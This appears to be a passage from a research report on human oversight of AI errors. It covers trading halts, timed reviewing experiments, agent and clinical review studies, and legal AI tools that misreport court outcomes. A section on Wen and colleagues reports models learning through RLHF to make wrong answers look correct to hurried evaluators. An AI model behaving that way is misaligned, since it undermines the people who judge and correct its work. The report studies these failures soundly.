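Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, and their selling may then cause it. China's experience in January 2016 is consistent with this. Its new rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, prices reached the 7% threshold within minutes of trading resuming after the first halt, and the authorities suspended the rules that evening.

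Prices might have fallen that far anyway, and thresholds only two percentage points apart left little room for a recovery. The American thresholds are at least six points apart. A 7% fall halted trading on four days in March 2020, and the S&P 500 did not go on to fall 13% on any of them.

The figures for single shares are also weak evidence against a strong rush to sell. When a share's price reaches its band, traders can see that a pause may be seconds away, yet about nine times in ten no pause follows. The evidence is weak because some traders may have rushed to sell before the price reached the band, and nobody can observe how the same shares would have traded without a band.

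Halts can also push trading elsewhere. If one exchange halts trading while another stays open, people who badly want to sell will use the open one, where there may be few buyers. The American rules prevent the simplest version of this, because the bands apply on every exchange that trades the share and market-wide halts cover futures too. But the agreement on bands doesn't cover options, and traders may turn to related shares that are still trading.

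It is less clear whether the bands prevent mistaken trades. The exchanges that run the LULD Plan believe it has reduced both the harm from sudden price moves and the number of erroneous trades, but an SEC white paper on the introduction of the bands found no reduction in clearly erroneous trades. The white paper deserves more weight on erroneous trades because the exchanges designed the system and have some interest in defending it. The bands could still be worthwhile if they gave traders time to respond to sudden moves.

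### When an AI agent places the order

European law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm decides such things as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human intervention. This covers programs with fixed rules, and it seems to cover AI agents too, such as a language model that chooses shares and places orders by itself. In the United States, a broker must apply its limits to every order it sends to an exchange, whether the order came from a person or an AI agent.

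These limits mainly protect the broker and the market, so they may do little for the customer who uses the agent. Suppose an agent confuses two companies with similar names and puts a customer's entire $20,000 into the wrong one. The price is normal, the order is small and the customer has the money, so no limit blocks it. The customer could prevent this by requiring the agent to ask for approval before any trade above $1,000.

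Limits at each firm would also do little if many firms' AI systems made the same mistake. Systems that learned from similar data might all sell at once, each staying within its own firm's limits. A kill switch at one firm would stop only that firm's orders. A market-wide halt would stop everyone, but staff at each firm would then have 15 minutes to decide whether their own system was wrong, while seeing that the other firms' systems had sold too.

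## How well do people catch AI errors when time is short?

Price limits and trading halts work because software can detect an extreme number. A plausible but wrong diagnosis or message is harder for software to detect, so people still have to read diagnoses and messages. Researchers have measured how many of these errors readers catch, and a few have compared hurried readers with unhurried ones.

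### What a timer does

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues asked 316 people recruited online to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. The screen showed each alien's symptoms and its own treatment rules, which was everything participants needed to check the AI's advice. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

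Participants worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a timer that counted down 60 seconds for each alien and turned red at zero, though they could still answer afterward. Some got no AI advice, some saw it alongside the puzzle, and some saw it only after giving a first answer, which they could then change. Another group got a random mix of the three. Over-reliance here is the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that a participant also gave as their answer.

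| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Time per puzzle, no timer | Time per puzzle, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 s | 44 s | – | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 77% | 74% | 76 s | 41 s | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% | 76% | 79 s | 55 s | 36% | 44% |

When the advice came with the puzzle, people without a timer avoided 59% of the faulty recommendations, compared with 41% for people with one. Yet the timer lowered their scores by just three points, compared with 15 points for people without any AI. Most recommendations were good, and a second-best medicine earned half marks, so relying on the AI when rushed was a reasonable strategy in this game, even though it let more errors through. It would be a much worse strategy if a single wrong prescription could kill someone.

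An earlier experiment with 159 people gave a weaker result. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. Over-reliance was 56% with it and 51% without, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap seems to have been small partly because people who had worked with the timer kept hurrying after it disappeared. If the same is true of office work, reviewers may keep skimming for a while after they get more time.

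Which part of the decision is rushed also matters. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants answered first and then saw the AI's suggestion. Cutting the time for the first answer didn't consistently make people rely on the AI more, but cutting the time for the final decision usually made them rely on it less, presumably because they stuck with the answer they already had. Hurried people may keep whichever answer comes first, their own or the AI's, which would reconcile this result with the alien puzzles. But that wouldn't explain why over-reliance also rose slightly among the timed participants who had answered the alien puzzles before seeing any advice.

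Time pressure may also make it harder to tell good advice from bad. In van Rossum's master's thesis, *Under Pressure* (2025), 74 people judged patterns resembling QR codes with advice from an AI that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Given enough time, participants tended to go against the less accurate AI. Under time pressure this tendency weakened, but they did not rely more on the more accurate AI.

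### Does pressure affect everyone?

These results are averages, and people differ a lot. Swaroop and colleagues split their participants into a half that relied more on the AI and a half that relied less. The half someone was in during the first ten minutes predicted which half they would be in during the last ten, with or without a timer. The less reliant half scored higher than either the AI alone or people without AI. The more reliant half generally didn't beat the AI, so their checking added little.

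It is hard to tell in advance who will be in which half. None of the traits measured by a short personality questionnaire predicted over-reliance with statistical significance. *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025) had more success with a narrower trait, the tendency to leave decisions to others. In an online experiment, 810 people sorted facts about food from myths. Those with this tendency were more likely to seek and follow the AI's suggestions, and spent less time reading its explanations. However, nobody in that experiment was under time pressure.

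None of this shows whether a deadline mainly affects people who already rely heavily on AI or affects everyone a little. Answering that would require measuring the same people with and without time pressure. The alien experiment tried this, but participants kept hurrying even without the pressure.

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to real work. Twenty-eight trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Laboratories need this estimate because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts judged each image first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with an estimate from a working AI system. They had limited time for half of the images. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and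 made substantial errors on the rest.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing. In about 7% of the judgments made with AI (roughly 40 of 560), an expert who had been right without AI followed a wrong AI estimate to the wrong side. The 7% understates how persuasive the wrong estimates were, because the 560 judgments include those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone.

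Time pressure made these reversals worse, with final estimates further from the truth, but it didn't make them more frequent. There were only about 40 reversals across the two conditions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate change in frequency. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), which apparently analyses the same experiment, reports that the experts relied on the AI more when rushed. Their average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). The AI still improved the experts' estimates overall and offset some of the harm that time pressure did to their unaided work.

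The 2024 analysis also found that experts were more inclined to follow the AI when it repeated their own mistakes. Time pressure seemed to weaken this effect, contrary to what the researchers expected.

### Missing what an agent did

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and can make a mistake at any of them, whereas a tumour estimate is a single number. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user and logs its actions with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

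In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once during an hour-long session and could step in whenever they liked. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which changes the price.

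Two other tasks went better, with failures in one of nine attempts to order a pizza and five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers. The researchers chose tasks that the agent sometimes got wrong, so these figures don't show how often agents err in general. Some errors were visible. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, said this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

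Many participants found the log too long to review, so the second study compared three shorter summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text that linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, spending about nine minutes on a wrong answer compared with seven for the flowchart. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

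People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. This may be why the flowchart did worst. Sensible steps, such as visiting a museum's website and finding the ticket page, look the same whether or not the agent read the right price.

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the log and linked each requirement to its evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original log and four with the new display, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. A timer turned red after five minutes, but participants could continue. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

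| | Original log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average time when missing an error | 252 s | 234 s |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people find errors about 40 seconds faster, although with 13 cases on each side this could be chance. It didn't help them find more errors, and accuracy rose slightly only because participants rejected fewer right answers. People who missed an error also became more confident that the answer was right. One reason may be that the display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, including any it had not.

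Participants who missed an error had spent about as long as those who caught one. They often checked the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, while the error was somewhere else. A few more minutes might not have helped unless they had spent them on the step with the error.

Programmers have similar trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed a check, and sometimes passed the available checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some had run only generic tests that could not have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it on their screen.

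### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

Doctors in many clinics now receive AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and must approve each one before it is sent. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues tested how well this review works by having 20 practising primary-care doctors work through 18 patient messages in a simulated inbox. Four of the drafted replies contained planted errors.

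The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of them sent the faulty reply unchanged. The other misses must have come from doctors who edited a reply but left the error in, so a clinic that counted edits as proof of review would be misled.

The simulation shows that most errors can get through even when a qualified person has to give approval first. It doesn't show how many errors extra time would have prevented, because it didn't compare hurried doctors with unhurried ones. It also included only four errors, and a different four might have been easier or harder to spot.

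### Training that makes errors harder to see

An AI system can become more persuasive by accident if its training rewards answers that people approve of, whereas the planted errors in that simulation were not designed to persuade anyone. Wen and colleagues studied this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that human evaluators rate highly. Evaluators in the study had three to ten minutes to judge each answer, either to a question about a long passage or to a programming problem.

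After the training, evaluators approved more of the model's answers, but the answers were correct no more often than before. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Their sensitivity to errors, in the sense used in the stroke example, fell because the training had made the model's wrong answers look correct.

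Wen and colleagues' result comes from one training set-up and from models that are now well out of date. Developers have since shifted much of their training in mathematics and programming towards rewards that software can verify, such as whether a program passes its tests, so that part of the training no longer relies on hurried human evaluators. This doesn't help with summaries or advice, which no test can check, and a program can pass its tests and still be wrong, as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study found. Those programmers were also confident about errors they had missed, but the study doesn't show whether the agent's training contributed to this.

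### When there is too much to read

Reviewers can run out of time because there are so many outputs to check, even when no single output has a deadline. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of three people 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. The participants had backgrounds in the subjects being marked. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline marks. The researchers studied how the work felt and what tools would help, so their findings don't show how many marking errors people catch.

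Several small studies describe what people stop doing when a deadline approaches. They rely mostly on self-reports, and people may not remember or admit how little they checked. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their programming experiment. One said that when rushing, "I am more mindless because I just need to get it done". Another said that when really busy, they might not even notice they were doing it. Others deliberately skipped checks on work that didn't matter much.

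Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026) interviewed four people from different teams at a 28-hour programming contest for *Quick Build, Careful Check?*. All four said they meant to check what the AI produced. One normally asked for code in pieces small enough to follow, but had to accept bigger pieces during the contest. Another, a software engineer working on an unfamiliar data science problem, often couldn't judge the output at all, but had no such difficulty on familiar projects. This suggests that more time would have helped the first participant more than the second.

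*We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) draws on participants' accounts and observers' notes from a sprint in which twelve researchers, in three teams, had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with AI tools. Observers logged 33 uses of AI. They recorded that the teams accepted one output and modified five, but recorded no decision for the other 27. The teams may not have evaluated those outputs, they may have evaluated them privately, or the observers may have been too busy to write it down. Two teams said they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". One team turned the AI off while designing its experiment because a mistake there would have ruined all the later work. No teams worked without AI or with more time, so the sprint can't separate the effect of AI from that of the short deadline.

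Evidence from software development counts against the simple view that quality collapses once AI produces more than people can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) examines what happens when AI increases the amount of code awaiting review. The rates at which reviewers merged (accepted) proposed changes and later reverted (undid) them both stayed flat. Both would probably have risen if overwhelmed reviewers had started approving everything with little scrutiny.

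This is evidence that review can remain effective when volume rises sharply, and it deserves more weight than the recollections of a few contest participants. Reviewers may have found ways to concentrate on risky changes, or automated tests may have caught many of the errors in changes they no longer read. But if the revert rate stays flat, twice as many changes still means twice as many reverts. The figures also leave out defects that nobody has found yet or that somebody fixed another way.

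### Remedies and what they cost

**Explanations.** People short of time can follow faulty AI advice even when it comes with reasons they could check. In the alien experiments, participants could verify the reason for every recommendation on the screen, but those with a timer still followed 59% of the faulty ones when the advice appeared with the puzzle. According to Sankaran and Banerjee's summary of earlier research, explanations can make people accept advice whether or not it is right, but can reduce over-reliance when they make checking quicker. Explanations also take time to read. In the food experiment, the people most inclined to leave decisions to others spent the least time reading them, so the people who most needed the explanations probably benefited least from them.

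Confidence scores are the quickest remedy to use, since reading "62% confident" takes a second or two. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested them with people who were predicting strangers' incomes. The scores helped participants judge when to trust the AI, but didn't by themselves make the decisions they reached with its help more accurate. A score comes from the system being checked, so it isn't independent evidence. If the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong, though, scores may still help a reviewer with 82 answers and 20 minutes decide where to start.

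A reviewer who must answer before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare it with. Among the timed participants in the alien experiment, answering first reduced over-reliance from 59% to 44% but raised the time per puzzle from 41 to 55 seconds. At those speeds, a person would finish about 22 puzzles in 20 minutes by answering first, compared with about 29 when the advice came with the puzzle. The average score was only two points higher with the slower method. A reviewer with a long queue would therefore get fewer answers right in total by answering first, but would catch a larger share of the AI's errors.

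Without a time limit, answering before seeing the AI's answer added only three seconds. The X-ray experiment in *Who Goes First?* (2022) found no difference in time between readers who saw the AI's findings immediately and those who made their own diagnosis first. But experts who have already reached a conclusion may pay less attention to the AI, even when it is right.

It might be better to ask people for a first answer only where it helps most. On hard puzzles under time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues found that answering before seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy from 55% to 70% among people who relied more on the AI. People who relied less on it were about equally accurate either way, and were faster when they saw the advice immediately. This finding came from exploring the data after the experiment, so it still needs a direct test. A workplace would also have to know which cases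 were hard before anyone had looked at them.

### From volunteers to professionals

Most participants in the timer experiments were members of the public who had never seen the task before. One would expect professionals to do better, because they know things that aren't on the screen and may lose their job, or a patient, if they are wrong. There is some evidence that experience helps. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates.

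However, experienced people also miss errors. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier reviews of medical software, most of it older than today's AI. In those studies, clinicians abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases, and wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. The doctors who missed two-thirds of the planted errors were fully qualified. Professionals may also trust AI too little. The Copenhagen dispatchers recognised cardiac arrests no faster with an alert than without one, possibly because they preferred to ask their own questions.

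The experiments also suggest that people do worse when they review a finished AI output than when they examine the evidence themselves with an AI estimate alongside. A pathologist estimating tumour cells looks directly at the cells as well as the AI's number, while a doctor approving a drafted message has to go back to the patient's record to find out what is wrong with it. No study has given the same professionals both kinds of task.

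Errors were common in these laboratory studies, which probably made people better at catching them than they would be at work. The AI's advice was faulty in 40% of the alien puzzles, half of the answers in the last agent study were wrong, and four of the doctors' 18 drafts contained errors. Participants also knew that researchers were watching, and in the second and third Magentic-UI studies their only job was to decide whether finished answers were right. A doctor whose software errs once in 200 drafts may go weeks without seeing a mistake, and has other patients waiting. Nobody in these studies worked under such conditions long enough to get used to the software being right, so a clinic that wants to know how well its own doctors catch errors may have to plant some itself.

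## Which errors about court decisions get past a reader?

A lawyer has to check an AI summary of a court decision against the court's opinion, where the judges explain what they decided and why. Lawyers can often take as long as they need, but the quickest checks can't reveal some of the worst errors, such as naming the wrong winner.

### What a summary has to get right

In an invented case, *Ortiz v. Harbor Storage*, a flood ruins the furniture that Ms Ortiz keeps in a storage unit, and she sues the company 14 months later. The small print of her contract gave her only 12 months to sue, so the trial court dismisses her claim. An appeal court reverses, ruling that a deadline hidden in small print does not bind a customer. The state's supreme court then reverses the appeal court and rules for Harbor Storage, reinstating the dismissal because Ortiz signed the contract and could have read it.

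A court's disposition is what it did with the case, such as affirming, reversing or sending it back. In this case, the appeal court's reversal helped Ortiz and the supreme court's helped the company, so a reader can't tell who won from the word "reversed" alone.

To work that out, the reader needs the procedural history, meaning who sued, who won in the lower courts and who appealed.

The holding is the legal rule on which the decision rests. Other courts may have to follow it, so it matters to people who have never heard of Ortiz. The supreme court held that a customer who signs a contract has to meet a deadline in its small print.

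Later treatment is what courts do with the decision afterwards. The same case may continue, for example if the judges agree to hear it again. Or, years later, the court may overrule the decision, abandoning its rule in a dispute between other people. Overruling doesn't change who won the original case, so Ortiz would still have lost even if the court overruled *Ortiz* in 2040.

### Five errors, ranked by the work of finding them

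| Error | What a checker has to do |
|---|---|
| An invented case | Look up the name and citation in a legal database |
| An altered quotation | Open the opinion and search for the quoted words |
| A real case cited for something it does not say | Read the relevant part of the opinion and understand it |
| A reversed outcome | Work out what each court did, and whose view each passage gives |
| A decision that a later court overruled | Find later decisions and work out what they changed |

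Anyone with access to a database can find an invented case or an altered quotation, but the other three errors usually take legal training. The order is only approximate, because a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a case, may reveal an overruled decision in seconds. But *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI legal research tools, notes that a red flag in Westlaw's citator, KeyCite, means only that at least one point of law in the case is no longer good. The lawyer often still has to find out whether it is the point they want to use.

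Jeffrey Ehrlich, a specialist in appeals, calls a fabricated quotation from a real case the hardest error to detect, because it can match the court's style and even summarise its reasoning correctly (*How AI introduces errors into your documents*, 2026). This is true for someone who reads only the brief, however carefully, but a reader who opens the opinion and searches for the quoted words can find the error in about a minute. Westlaw's QuickCheck can also compare quotations with the original automatically, though Ehrlich warns that it examines only the text inside quotation marks and so can't catch a misstated holding.

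### How the wrong winner passes three checks

Suppose an AI tool produces this invented summary of the supreme court's decision:

> In *Ortiz v. Harbor Storage*, the state supreme court allowed a customer's claim to proceed, explaining that "a deadline nobody would notice is no deadline at all".

In the example, the case is real, the citation is correct and the quoted words appear in the supreme court's opinion. But the supreme court is quoting the appeal court there, just before disagreeing with it.

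The times below are rough estimates, not measurements, for a lawyer with a database subscription checking a fairly short opinion.

| Step | Estimated time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the citation | 1 minute | The case exists |
| Search the opinion for the quotation | 1 minute | The words match |
| Check the citator | 2 minutes | No later court has reversed or overruled the decision |
| Read the opinion's procedural history and final paragraph | 5 minutes | Harbor Storage won |
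| Read the supreme court's reasoning | 20 minutes | The deadline is enforceable |
| Read the appeal court's opinion | 10 minutes | The quotation comes from the court that the supreme court reversed |
| Check the court's list of filings for a rehearing or further appeal | 5 minutes | The outcome stands |

A citation look-up passes the summary because it checks only whether the case exists. The citator correctly shows that the supreme court's decision is good law, so it passes the summary too, even though that decision supports the opposite rule. The citator would have flagged the reversal if the summary had cited the appeal court's decision instead.

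For a brief that cites 20 cases like this one, the three quickest checks would take 80 minutes and miss the error. Adding the five-minute reading of each case would bring the total to three hours and show who won. All seven steps would take almost 15 hours. A lawyer without that much time could still catch reversed outcomes by reading two short parts of each opinion, but would be more likely to miss a misstated holding.

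The lawyer has to read both parts, because the court may state in the final paragraph only that it reverses the lower court's judgment. A reader who knows that Ortiz lost at trial, but not that she won her first appeal, could think the reversal means she won.

In a preliminary test, Magesh and colleagues found a similar problem with Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's research assistant. It still gave the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws, which the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The answer linked to a real case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which no court had overturned and which had a positive symbol in the citator. But the answer relied on that case's description of an older decision, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled.

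### Early models and the coin toss

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), the first large test of how well language models report court decisions, is now mainly of historical interest. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The models had no legal database to search, so they had to answer from what they had learned in training.

One task gave the model a case's name and citation and asked whether the court had affirmed or reversed. The researchers used 5,000 cases from the US Supreme Court and 5,000 from the federal appeal courts, leaving out unclear results such as partial reversals. Random guesses would be wrong half the time. The models were wrong between 40% and 54% of the time, depending on the model, the court and whether the prompt included worked examples. GPT-4 had the lowest error rate, 40%, on Supreme Court cases without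 examples. On appeal court cases it was wrong 49% to 50% of the time, so its answers were barely more reliable than guessing.

The models also made many errors about how courts later treated a decision. When asked what year the Supreme Court had overruled each of 279 decisions, they answered wrongly 73% to 98% of the time. Naming a year is much harder than choosing between two answers, and an answer that was off by even one year counted as wrong. When asked the same question about decisions that the court had never overruled, GPT-4 supplied a year 53% of the time, and PaLM 2 did so every time.

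Dahl and colleagues had no answer key for a case's holding or for what happened next in the case, so they put each question to a model twice and counted an error if the two answers contradicted each other. Two contradictory answers can't both be right, but a model can also give the same wrong answer twice, so the method gives only a minimum error rate. For holdings, that minimum was 60% or higher for every model and level of court. For the later history of Supreme Court cases, GPT-4's minimum was 8%, which is misleadingly low because GPT-4 tended to answer that the case had ended with the Supreme Court's decision. The Court often sends cases back to lower courts, and the method couldn't count that mistake when GPT-4 repeated it.

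### Tools that search a legal database

Legal publishers responded to cases invented by AI with tools that use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a database for relevant documents, and a language model uses them to write an answer. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three such tools: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI.

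They wrote or collected 202 questions:

- 80 on general legal research, including questions from practice bar exams
- 70 on law that varies between courts or had recently changed
- 22 that contained a false premise
- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. An accurate answer had to be correct and cite sources that supported it. An answer was hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave correct information with no source for its main points. A fourth person independently graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them.

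| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers | about 21% | about 44% | about 45% |

The last row, calculated from the rounded figures above it, shows that nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers were wrong in some way. Its 17% hallucination rate is less reassuring than it looks because it gave few complete answers. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working without a database, but far more often than a lawyer would expect from the publishers' advertising.

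One answer from the Westlaw tool wrongly described the Nebraska Supreme Court as having reversed *Millbrook v. United States*, a 2013 US Supreme Court decision. The Nebraska opinion didn't even mention *Millbrook*. An American lawyer might notice the error without opening either case, because a state court can't reverse the US Supreme Court on federal law. Other answers got a court's decision backwards, but the decision they described was possible, so nothing in the text would make a lawyer suspicious. For example, one answer described *Doo v. Packwood*, a California case, as finding a ban on running a grocery store in a building potentially unenforceable. The appeal court had actually reversed a trial court for saying so.

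### Why the right document is not enough

The false summary of *Ortiz* came from the right opinion. A court that reverses another court usually explains what that court said. It also describes each side's arguments, including those it rejects, and a dissenting judge may argue for the opposite result. An opinion can therefore contain several passages that discuss the same question in similar legal language, only some of which state what the court decided.

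Magesh and colleagues give several examples of tools mixing up these passages. The answers below came from the Westlaw tool, except the one about *Byrd*, which came from Lexis+ AI.

| Case | What the tool reported | What the opinion shows |
|---|---|---|
| *Chizmar v. Mackie* | Alaska's supreme court refused damages for emotional harm without physical injury | This was the trial court's ruling, and the supreme court reversed it |
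| *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* | A federal sentencing law is unconstitutional | The defendant argued this, and the court disagreed |
| *Bragg v. Linden Research* | The court recognised players' rights in what they create in a computer game | The court was describing an announcement by the company |
| *Byrd v. State* | Sleeping on state-owned land without permission is a crime in Missouri | The court described this law and then struck it down |

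Searching by similarity of text may make such errors more likely. If someone asks whether a hidden deadline binds a customer, the appeal court's words in *Ortiz* closely match the question. The sentence rejecting them might be "We disagree", which doesn't resemble the question at all. If the software passes only the matching passage to the model, the model gets the appeal court's answer without the rejection. If it passes the whole opinion, the model still has to work out what "We disagree" refers to. Magesh and colleagues could see which documents each tool retrieved but not which passages it passed to the model, so they often couldn't tell where an error had started.

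They estimated how often each cause contributed to the hallucinated answers, some of which had more than one cause. For the Westlaw tool, faulty reasoning contributed to 61% and poor searching to 20%. For Lexis+ AI, faulty reasoning contributed to 28% and poor searching to 47%. Better searching would therefore probably have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool, which often made mistakes about documents that looked relevant.

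The Westlaw tool also sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing a case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the sentence first and then withheld the citation because the case had a red flag. If so, a feature meant to keep bad law out of the answer removed the reader's easiest way to discover the error.

### The case against the study

Both publishers disputed the findings, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a lawyer's review of the study and the response to it. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had found a lower hallucination rate. A legal technology blog quoted by LLRX says the objections should be taken seriously, but notes that the publishers haven't released their data. Without that data, nobody outside the companies can tell whether their tests used easier questions, a narrower definition of an error or a better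 version of the software.

The blog also calls the study's original method imperfect and limited by restricted access. The first version left out Westlaw AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. It instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only practical guides written by the company's lawyers and so couldn't answer many of the questions. Thomson Reuters granted access after the first results came out, and the researchers found that the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as the other two tools.

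The test questions may also have been harder than the ones lawyers ask every day. Magesh and colleagues agree that they made the test challenging, and say they weren't estimating how often the tools err in ordinary use. They wanted to know whether searching a database had solved the problem, as the publishers claimed, and difficult questions can show that it hadn't. The result doesn't mean that one in three answers lawyers got from Westlaw's tool in 2024 was wrong.

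The researchers published their questions before running the test, when they had tried only one of the 202 on any of the tools, so they could hardly have chosen the questions because the tools got them wrong. The tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions, so leaving those out as trick questions would have lowered the tools' overall accuracy. Errors also appeared in every category, including the bar exam questions.

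With only 202 questions, chance could have shifted the results somewhat. Rough 95% confidence intervals for the hallucination rates are 12% to 22% for Lexis+ AI and 27% to 40% for the Westlaw tool. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, at least on questions like these.

The counting method is a more serious limitation for comparing the tools. One false statement made the whole answer count as hallucinated, and the Westlaw tool's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. So the Westlaw tool's error rate per statement may not have been much higher. But a lawyer who relies on the whole answer has to check all of it, and a longer answer takes longer to check.

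### Have reversed outcomes become rarer?

Reversed outcomes may well be rarer than in 2024, because language models have improved greatly, but the published results don't establish this. LexisNexis released a new assistant, Protégé, in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new version of its CoCounsel assistant in August 2025. The 2024 error rates don't apply to either product, so LLRX advises reading the study with caution.

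The evidence about newer tools in LLRX and Ehrlich's article consists of individual cases. In *United States v. Farris* in April 2026, a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading legal arguments in briefs that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025, although all the authorities cited were real. Ehrlich describes an error about later treatment in his own work, in which an AI tool wrongly stated that a supreme court had agreed to review an important case. He corrected this, but the model he was using kept repeating over several sessions that the case was no longer binding. These examples show that such errors still happen but not how often, because nobody counted the correct answers.

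Repeating the 2024 test on current tools would help answer the question but wouldn't settle it. Magesh and colleagues' published rates group reversed outcomes with other errors, so the total could fall even if reversed outcomes were just as common. Some of the correct answers have also changed. The researchers marked Ask Practical Law AI wrong for saying that people under domestic violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, the group of states covered by one federal appeal court. That court had struck down the ban in 2023, but the US Supreme Court overturned that ruling in June 2024, about two months after the test, so the same answer would now be right.

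A better test would use cases in which one court reversed another and ask the tools who won at each stage. Cases that every court decided the same way are less useful, because a tool that confuses the trial court with the supreme court would still name the right winner.

Tools that search a database may have changed which errors are left for lawyers to find. Ehrlich says these tools meaningfully reduce invented cases but can still misstate what a real case says. Suppose a lawyer's drafts used to contain 60 invented cases and 40 misstatements of real ones. Checking that every cited case exists would have caught the 60 invented ones. If a new tool removes all of those and changes nothing else, the same check catches none of the 40 remaining errors.

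## Why did lawyers and judges who had time to check miss the errors?

Court filings and judges' rulings have contained AI errors that people had days or weeks to find. In most documented cases, the people responsible checked very little or none of the text, so these cases are weaker evidence than they seem of how often careful readers miss AI errors.

### Two orders that judges withdrew

On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders who accused the drug company CorMedix of lying about one of its products. On 22 July, CorMedix's lawyer wrote to him about errors in his opinion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025) reproduces part of the letter, which confirms that the opinion misstated the outcomes of three cases. In each case, the court had granted a motion to dismiss, but the opinion stated that the court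 had denied it.

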